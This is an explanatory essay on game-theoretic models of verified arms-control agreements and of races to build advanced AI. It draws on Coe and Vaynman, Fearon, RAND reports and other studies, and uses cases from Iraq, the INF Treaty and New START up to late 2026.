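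Without an agreement, a player who is fined may not know why and may take the fine as an attack. Talk helped even though it changed no payoffs, as it did in the four-player games of Vespa and colleagues. Returns were higher, though, when players could renew the agreement than when they had only one conversation. Fines can also be small, which matters when some apparent offences are mistakes.

The groups policed themselves only in part. They decided whom to fine and paid for doing so, but the experimenters supplied reliable records of what each player had done and deducted the fines. Fishers, herders and states have to keep track of behaviour and enforce penalties themselves. A state that breaks an arms agreement can dispute the evidence and refuse to pay, so the others need penalties they can impose without its consent, such as withholding trade or resuming their own weapons programmes.

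## Why are verified agreements rare when both sides would gain?

A verified agreement is a negotiated pact whose parties can check whether the others are keeping it, though no outside authority enforces it. Such agreements are rare partly because the inspections that prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Governments also have a reason to hold out for better terms when they expect an agreement to last.

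States have nearly always armed without agreed limits, even though verified agreements don't depend on trust and so ought to be common. Suppose Ann and Bob agree not to build a new weapon, and Ann would find out at once if Bob started. She could then start building too, so Bob would gain nothing by cheating that he couldn't have gained without an agreement. Both save the cost of the weapons if they keep to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output.

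The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A government can reduce this secrecy by letting its rival inspect its bases and factories, so Coe and Vaynman ask why governments seldom do this.

### What else an inspector learns

An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base and what other weapons it holds. Coe and Vaynman call the conflict between proving compliance and protecting such secrets the transparency–security trade-off.

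In their model, two states, Ann and Bob, divide something worth 1 in every round. Bob might arm, and Ann wants to stop him. In each round Ann either makes Bob an offer or takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of her own, which ends the bargaining. If she makes an offer, Bob chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept. If he accepts, he chooses whether to spend money on arming, which may or may not produce a weapon. Ann is more likely to detect this spending if Bob has allowed monitoring, but allowing it may also improve her prospects in a conflict and worsen his.

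Without a deal, Bob stays closed and arms, and Ann may respond with conflict or an arms race. In a deal, Bob agrees not to arm, and Ann makes him more generous offers in return. The table lists the factors that determine whether they can reach a deal, with values for an example in which Ann would turn to conflict if there were no deal or if she caught Bob cheating.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
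|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next round | 0.9 |
| k | Cost to Bob of arming for one round | 0.2 |
| λ | Chance that a round of arming succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that Ann detects arming that has not yet succeeded | 0.4 if Bob is closed |
| N | Bob's total payoff once he has the weapon | 8 |
| X | Ann's total payoff from a conflict before then | 6 if Bob is closed |
| Y | Bob's total payoff from a conflict before then | 3 if Bob is closed |

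The disputed benefits are worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, or 10. A conflict leaves Ann and Bob with 9 between them, so a deal saves them 1. This saving, S, is the most that Ann can use to reward Bob for keeping the deal.

A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that Bob must lose at least as much by cheating as he gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ(N − Y) − k.

The left side is the chance that cheating ends the deal, multiplied by the deal's value to Bob. Cheating ends the deal if it succeeds, because Bob then reveals his weapon, or if it fails and Ann notices. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost.

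The security requirement is that the deal must be worth enough to keep both sides in it:

1 + δX + δ[λN + (1 − λ) × 3] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The left side adds up the benefits of the present round, what Ann could get next round by using against Bob what she has learned, and what Bob could get by shutting her out and arming openly. The 3 is Bob's payoff from a conflict if he has shut Ann out. If the sum is more than 10, no division of the benefits can satisfy both of them.

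Suppose every extra ten percentage points of detection add 0.1 to Ann's payoff from a conflict and take 0.1 from Bob's.

| Chance of detection | Bob's loss from cheating | Bob's gain from cheating | Sum for the security requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (closed) | 0.47 | 0.70 | 9.80 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.74 | 9.98 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 10.07 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 10.25 |

Ann needs a detection rate of at least 83 per cent to be sure that Bob won't cheat, but Bob is safe only if the rate is at most 62 per cent. No level of openness satisfies both, so they end up in a conflict that leaves them worse off than a deal would. If the same inspections gave Ann only a fifth of the military advantage, any rate of 74 per cent or more would work.

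Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether Bob was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Even if Bob could arm quickly and Ann could respond only slowly, she would face the same danger without a deal, so a deal with perfect monitoring would leave her no worse off.

The trade-off is more severe for some weapons and countries than for others. Making the uranium or plutonium for a nuclear bomb takes a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without seeing much else. Turning that material into a bomb takes less space and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Inspections also weaken security more in a state where the government controls the press and the army runs the relevant sites, because outsiders know less about it to begin with.

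### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected years later. American intelligence agencies therefore didn't treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was complying. Investigators later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

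Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspections because they endangered his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

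This evidence explains Iraq's behaviour well. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for many analysts' earlier belief that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. Their further claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off is much less certain. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into presidential palaces, and the United States invaded four months later. An American government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have invaded no matter how much he revealed.

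### Battleships, armies and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to what each side could observe on its own. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. By contrast, a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

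Inspectors could have checked armies and air forces. The Allies had inspected Germany closely after 1918, and both British and French officials thought the inspections had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused them. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know.

Britain's fear doesn't quite match the model, in which the inspecting side might exploit what it learns. British ministers worried that France, a friendly country, would discover that Britain was too weak to defend it against Germany as promised. The episode supports the broad claim that openness is risky, but part of the risk was losing credibility with an ally.

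During the Cold War, both superpowers recognised that inspections could also expose secrets. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that the United States would use inspections for spying, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with cheese: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese" (quoted in Fearon, 1998, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*).

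Most of the agreements that followed covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, when both sides had better satellites and could count missile silos from space.

Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and sensitive factories. In the second round, the United States proposed access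 to only one production plant on each side, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

The sensor reduced the trade-off by revealing only what was needed to check compliance. Neutral inspectors could do the same if they reported only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust them, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not.

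The INF case is a weaker test of the theory. Coe and Vaynman measure how severe the trade-off was by what officials thought at the time, and Soviet officials changed their minds after Gorbachev came to power, when the leadership concluded that the army's secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence. Leaders who wanted a deal for other reasons would have had a motive to reach this conclusion. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending inspections would have prevented.

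### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it includes no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Satellites were little help in detecting violations because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look alike.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States couldn't prove otherwise. The Soviet Union had faced almost no consequences for cheating by the time Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

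States signed the convention even though nobody could check compliance. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return, and it could accept the convention whether or not it worked, so this isn't a clear counterexample to Coe and Vaynman. When governments later tried to add inspections, they met the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft plan, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

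### Holding out for better terms

Even when both sides can accept the inspections, they have to agree on what to limit. The political scientist James Fearon argues that researchers have paid too much attention to cheating and too little to this earlier stage. There are usually many possible agreements that both sides would prefer to no agreement, but they disagree about which is best.

Fearon divides the problem into two phases. In the bargaining phase, each side holds out for its preferred deal until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. In the enforcement phase, the two sides play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they have chosen, and a side that cheats gains until the other detects it and responds. Each side anticipates the enforcement phase while bargaining, so if neither deal would be enforceable,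 neither side bargains seriously.

Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between two deals. Each deal pays one of them 1 a year and the other nothing, and having no deal costs each of them 1 a year. Both discount the future at a yearly rate of r, so a lower r means they care more about the future. If Ann gets the deal she prefers instead of the one Bob prefers, she is better off by 1 every year forever, which is worth 1/r today. That is 10 if r is 10 per cent and 50 if r is 2 per cent.

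Ann can either concede now or wait a little longer. Waiting costs her 1 a year, but she wins the prize if Bob concedes first. If h is the yearly rate at which Bob concedes, she is indifferent when h × 1/r = 1, which means that h equals r. The same is true for Bob. In the equilibrium where both may hold out, each therefore concedes at a rate of r a year, and they wait 1/(2r) years on average. Fearon's general formula for the average wait is

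(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the difference between the two deals, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two sides lose each year without an agreement.

A low r, however, makes a deal easier to enforce. If cheating yields 2 a year until the other side responds, the player who gains less from the deal will keep it only if the response comes within 0.41/r years.

| Yearly discount rate (r) | Longest delay in responding that still deters cheating | Average wait for a deal |
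|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 5 years |
| 5% | 8 years | 10 years |
| 2% | 20 years | 25 years |

When players care more about the future, a deal is easier to enforce but takes longer to reach. A permanent treaty gives each side more to lose by cheating, but also more reason to hold out for better terms. This complicates the advice of Oye and other political scientists to lengthen the "shadow of the future", which means making future dealings matter more to each side. Fearon finds that states should agree faster when the benefits of cooperating will last only a short time, as when central banks act together to steady a currency.

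The table shows the longest average waits that the model predicts. In some other equilibria, one side is likely to give in at once. Delays are also shorter when having no deal is more costly. In one of Fearon's examples, with a yearly cost of 5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the two sides agree within a year 63 per cent of the time.

A more serious objection is that Ann and Bob could split the difference. Standard bargaining theory predicts that they would agree immediately if they knew how much each loses without a deal and could propose any compromise. But governments rarely know how badly a rival needs a deal, and each wants to seem to need it less than it does. A state can signal lower need by holding out, because waiting hurts and a state that suffers more will give in sooner. When each side knows only that the other's yearly loss without a deal is between 1 and 2, Fearon's model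 gives an average wait of nearly 11 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent. That version still allows only two deals. Once the parties can offer compromises, some models predict long delays and others predict none, so the theory shows that a standoff can be rational but not how often to expect one.

Trade talks offer some evidence that governments delay agreement by holding out for better terms. In the Kennedy Round of world trade negotiations, which ended in 1967, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' legal authority was about to expire. The Uruguay Round ran past several deadlines as the United States and Europe each waited for the other to make concessions on farm subsidies. Cheating was not the main worry in either round.

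Fearon also reads the early Cold War as a war of attrition. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military output forever, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not "cheaply" give up. Dulles expected a better deal later, so better inspections alone would probably not have persuaded him to sign an agreement in 1955.

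This reading differs from Coe and Vaynman's, but the two are largely compatible. Fearon agrees that satellites made serious talks possible in the 1960s. But once the SALT I talks began, the hardest questions were how many missile defence sites to allow and which missiles to count. Monitoring may therefore determine whether governments negotiate at all, and disagreement over terms how long the talks take. Histories of negotiations will also tend to understate the problem of cheating, because governments seldom open talks on agreements they couldn't enforce.

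### Does compliance show that an agreement works?

States keep most of the agreements they sign, and some scholars have concluded from this that enforcement matters little. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that this conclusion could be wrong. As Fearon explains, they argued that governments make agreements only as "deep" as they expect to be able to enforce. A deeper agreement makes the parties depart further from what they would have done anyway.

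For example, suppose a country plans to build 1,000 missiles. It will readily comply with a limit of 1,100, since it doesn't have to change its plans. A limit of 300 would save a lot of money and greatly reduce the danger if its rival accepted the same limit, but the temptation to cheat would also be much greater. If governments sign only agreements like the first, arms control will achieve nothing even though every government complies.

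Three treaties show why we need to look at depth as well as compliance:

| Treaty | Checks | Compliance | What the parties gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale | Little for the United States, and a large programme for the Soviet Union if it had complied |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspections until 2001 | Both sides destroyed their missiles, but the United States later accused Russia of building a new one | 2,692 missiles |
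| New START, 2010 | Inspections and regular notifications, which Russia stopped during the war in Ukraine | Both sides stayed close to the limits or below them | Some American weapons, but few or no deployed Russian ones |

The INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missile, is the best evidence that inspections can support a fairly deep agreement. The United States withdrew in 2019 over a new Russian missile, which Russia said was within the permitted range. The alleged violation came after the inspections had ended, but it is unclear whether continuing them would have helped, since inspectors with access to one plant might have missed it anyway.

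New START fits the warning better. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. When it took effect in 2011, Russia already had slightly fewer warheads than the limit and only 521 missiles and bombers. CBS News' *Arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons to expire* cites a State Department estimate that Russia did not significantly exceed the limits after it suspended inspections. Satellites and fear of an American response may have helped keep Russia within the limits, but Russia may also not have wanted to build more while it was paying for a war.

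Fearon accepts the warning about compliance but questions the claim that fear of cheating keeps agreements shallow. If it did, leaders would have complained about missing out on deep cuts and worked hard to improve inspections. He finds little sign of this in the 1950s, when many American officials preferred to build more weapons. But the INF negotiators of the 1980s spent years redesigning inspections to allow a deeper agreement. The obstacle to deeper agreements seems to have changed with leaders' aims.

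### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Four months earlier, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States had not replied when the treaty expired (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). President Donald Trump then called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. He described the old one as "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*).

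The Trump administration wants the next treaty to include China. Kroenig and Marine (2026) argue in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that treaties between the United States and Russia alone are no longer adequate, because China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), published by Moscow's Kommersant (2026), reported that the United States and Russia were holding no dialogue on the subject. Its source said Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

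Under Fearon's theory, we would expect a government to turn down a modest deal in the hope of a better one when both sides think the next treaty will last. But the American government may also have wanted the freedom to expand its forces. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, accused it of this in July. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026), he said the United States had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads back onto its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, though it had not officially announced an increase. Either motive would have led the government to let the treaty lapse, so we can't tell from the refusal alone which mattered more.

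On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also included no timetable, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said it would not force countries to comply. In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that there were still no negotiations on a new treaty. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks, which may leave room for negotiations.

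The three countries are far apart on terms. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, Russia's at about 4,600 and China's at more than 600. Neither the United States nor Russia wants to cut its stockpile to China's level, and China has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it permanently behind. In talks among several states, a state that holds out too long sometimes risks being left out of a deal among the others. That threat would hardly worry China, which would benefit if the United States and Russia cut their forces without it.

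Checking a limit on warheads would also be difficult. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't detect how many warheads a missile carries or how many are in storage. Lewis thinks an agreement to cut warheads would need inspections beyond anything China has accepted in any context.

Lewis therefore proposes that each country simply pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. At the last exchange of data, in September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia had 540. Lewis estimates that China has about 490, or about 640 if it has filled all its new silos. None of them would have to give up weapons or admit inspectors, though the three would need to agree on which Chinese silos and bombers count.

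The pledge avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, and it leaves little to bargain over because it requires little of each country. Its main value would be to discourage increases that each country might otherwise plan in response to the others. It wouldn't stop them from adding warheads to the missiles they already have.

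## Is a contest over a dangerous technology a repeated game?

A contest over a dangerous technology is a repeated game only as long as nobody can win it for good and no single mistake can end it for everyone. The nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union turned out to be a repeated game. Researchers disagree about whether the race to build advanced AI is one too.

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on four conditions. The players must expect later rounds, since otherwise a defector has nothing to lose. They must survive their mistakes, or they can't learn from them. They must see enough of each other's moves to respond. And a player who falls behind must still be able to punish the one who is ahead.

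| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Later rounds | Decades of tests, deployments and talks | Many new models so far, but one breakthrough might end the contest |
| Survivable mistakes | Accidents and crises stopped short of nuclear war | Survivable so far, but losing control of a superhuman system might not be |
| Visible moves | Tests and missile silos are hard to hide | Large data centres are visible, but the abilities of unreleased models are not |
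| A loser who can retaliate | Submarines and silos could survive a first strike | Disputed |

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most or all important work, lacks much of what steadied the nuclear rivalry. A country that lost the race to build it would have no equivalent of a nuclear second strike, progress would be hard to verify, and diplomats might have years to build institutions, whereas nuclear rivals had decades.

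The nuclear record looks more reassuring than it should, because we can study only the crises that people survived. If one commander had decided differently during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, there might have been no later rounds to learn from.

### How nuclear rivals learned

In 1987 the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that American and Soviet leaders had gradually learned to manage their rivalry. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same goals, from complex learning, in which it also revises its goals. Nye looked for both in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the risk of accidental or unauthorised use, the spread of weapons to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the design of nuclear forces.

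Some of this learning followed the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. Within a year, the two governments had set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Other lessons began as theory. Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that a small community of American strategists and scientists had worked out the case for arms control before governments adopted it. They reasoned that each side is safer when neither can disarm the other by striking first. Missile defences could therefore be dangerous, because a well-defended state might feel free to attack. Members took this idea into the American government and discussed it with Soviet scientists at private conferences. In 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it.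 Five years later, the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

If Soviet leaders had come to accept the theory, this was complex learning. If they mainly feared that the United States would build better defences, it was ordinary bargaining. We can't tell which from their signature. Learning can also be undone, as when the United States left the treaty in 2002. Even if Soviet leaders did come to accept the theory, it took them until 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

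AI developers may have much less time. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and warns that rivals in a hurry neglect safety. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, worries more about a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster, more open race might be more stable. A short race would leave states less time to misjudge their rivals, but also less time to learn in the way Nye and Adler described.

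### When one side can win for good

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the loser can no longer punish the winner. The possibility of gaining one changes the grim-trigger condition. Suppose that if Ann defects, she has a probability w of a final win worth W from the next round on. Otherwise, she and Bob defect for ever and earn 0. Cooperation is then at least as good for her when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + δwW.

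These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real contest. If δ is 0.9, g is 1 and W is 50, cooperation is worth 10 and defection is worth 2 + 45w.

| Chance of a final win (w) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.5 |
| 18% | 10 | 10.1 |
| 30% | 10 | 15.5 |

Cooperation fails when w is above about 0.18, even though cooperating would be worth five times as much as defecting if nobody could win outright.

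The usual advice to lengthen the shadow of the future helps little when the prize is permanent, because greater patience raises the value of winning as well as the value of cooperating. Suppose the win is worth 5 a round for ever, so that W is 5/(1 − δ). Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of steady cooperation from 10 to 100, but it also increases W from 50 to 500. The highest w at which Ann still cooperates rises only from 18 to 20 per cent, and it can't go any higher.

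The risk of a shared disaster, by contrast, makes defection less attractive. Suppose Ann has a 50 per cent chance of winning, which makes defection worth 24.5, but her attempt may also cause a disaster that lowers her payoff by 100. A 16 per cent chance of disaster is enough to reduce the value of defection back to about 10. Much of the argument about AI is over whether the chance of winning or the chance of disaster is larger.

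In the collection with Brundage and Kreps, James Fearon argues that a decisive win over a nuclear power is unlikely, even with AGI. To attack safely, a country would need to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or build a nearly perfect defence. It could not test either plan under real conditions, and the rival could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, systems cut off from networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race can still retaliate against an invasion, so the contest continues.

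The early nuclear age offers some support for this view. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it did not end the contest. But its stockpile was small for much of that time, so this is weak evidence about what a larger lead would do.

Leaders act on their beliefs about w, whatever its true value. As Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it with a first strike may still attack to prevent this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking.

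### A single race

The earliest well-known model of an AI race has only one round. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to the level of safety it chose. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity (how much it minds losing) if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

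Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader's advantage is worth 0.2 units of safety. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it by choosing s − 0.2. With full enmity, losing is worth nothing, so the trailing team will overtake whenever s is above 0.2. The leader therefore keeps s at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is only one-half, losing is worth s/2, so overtaking is worthwhile only when s is above 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety, so disaster is most likely when the lead is small and enmity is high.

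Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. Each team in their model chooses only once, so a team can use this information to judge how much safety it must sacrifice to win, but not to reward restraint later. Players in a repeated game, by contrast, need to see each other's moves so that they can reward restraint in later rounds.

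### Many rounds, until someone gets there

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race both as a single choice and as a repeated one. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one develops AGI, and the winner gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risks of misuse, war or loss of control.

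For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3.

| Country's pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 5 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 71 | 56 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 55 | 40 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 39 | 24 |

When c is 5, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, it does better by matching its rival, as in a stag hunt. The threshold is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here. A larger c can make mutual restraint stable, but it never makes restraint the best reply to an accelerating rival, because the country then loses c whether or not it accelerates too.

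In the repeated version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose these returns are 3 each a round if both keep to the baseline and 1 each if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 5. If both play grim trigger and c is 5, the totals are:

| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Cooperate | Defect |
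|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 69 |
| 30% | 67 | 65 |
| 50% | 63 | 66 |

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make restraint last, but only while AGI seems far enough away. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI arriving. If that chance rose as the technology improved, restraint would become harder to sustain just as the danger grew, and countries that expected this might stop cooperating earlier, much as players do before a known last round. In their model, acceleration changes who is likely to reach AGI first but doesn't make it arrive sooner, so the model omits one of the main benefits of slowing down, which is more time to make the technology safe.

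*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, suggests that repetition can even make the rivalry worse. It begins with a one-shot game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition intensifies the rivalry. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes shared risks that accumulate over time.

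Root's result is consistent with the folk theorem, under which repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that players will choose it. Repetition can also increase the gain from cheating. If sabotage in one round leaves a rival weaker in the next, each round changes the payoffs of the one after it, and Kenneth Oye's condition for reciprocity no longer holds.

Accumulated risk can also create a social dilemma where there was none. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 points each a round and two safe ones earn 1, so both would do better being unsafe if there were no risk. But unsafe developers build up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of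 avoiding the loss. Once the risk is above about 13 per cent, both would be better off if both were safe, yet the unsafe choice still earns more in every round. In the experiment, players who had fallen behind were the ones drawn to the unsafe choice.

### Slowing down without an outside enforcer

The leader in a technology race may be able to persuade a rival to drop out. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study this in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their model, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the rival agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. Similarly, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

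Simply paying the laggard to hold back may not work, because it falls further behind while it does so. Once it can no longer compete, the leader has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard can foresee this from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. This preserves the laggard's ability to retaliate, which it would lose if the leader gained a decisive advantage.

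Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for winning is large, rivals can reach a deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to offer anything. A deal can work even if one side can't fully check whether the other is keeping its promise.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether AI companies could slow down on their own. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

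If the risk is low, the firms race in equilibrium. If it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

Their formulas can be used to calculate how risky racing must be for both firms to gain by slowing down. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced at full speed, that safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and that the firms start level with each other and with safety. Both would then do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing for ever if racing carried a risk equivalent to at least 5 per cent a year. This threshold counts only the firms' own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to others, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

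Restraint can work here because if one firm speeds up alone, its rival soon does too. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, a cheater can build a larger lead before the other responds, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. In their model, a firm that gets ahead earns more but can never win permanently, so the results are of little use for understanding a race in which one firm or country could end the contest.

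### Which game is the AI race?

Some people argue that the AI race is a single round because the loser would have no chance to respond. A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas with AGI, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". Ash concludes that deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster were well above 50 per cent.

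The post accepts that the game is played once but denies that it is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. The side that builds it first loses control of it with probability q, and losing control causes a disaster of size D for both sides. If the first builder keeps control, it gains W and the other side loses W. If both sides race, each has an even chance of building it first.

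Racing improves Ann's position by (1 − q)W whatever Bob does. If he has paused, it gives her the prize. If he is racing, it gives her an even chance instead of certain defeat. But racing adds to the risk of disaster only if Bob would have paused, because otherwise he creates the same risk anyway. If p is the probability that he pauses, pausing is at least as good for Ann when

p × q × D ≥ (1 − q) × W.

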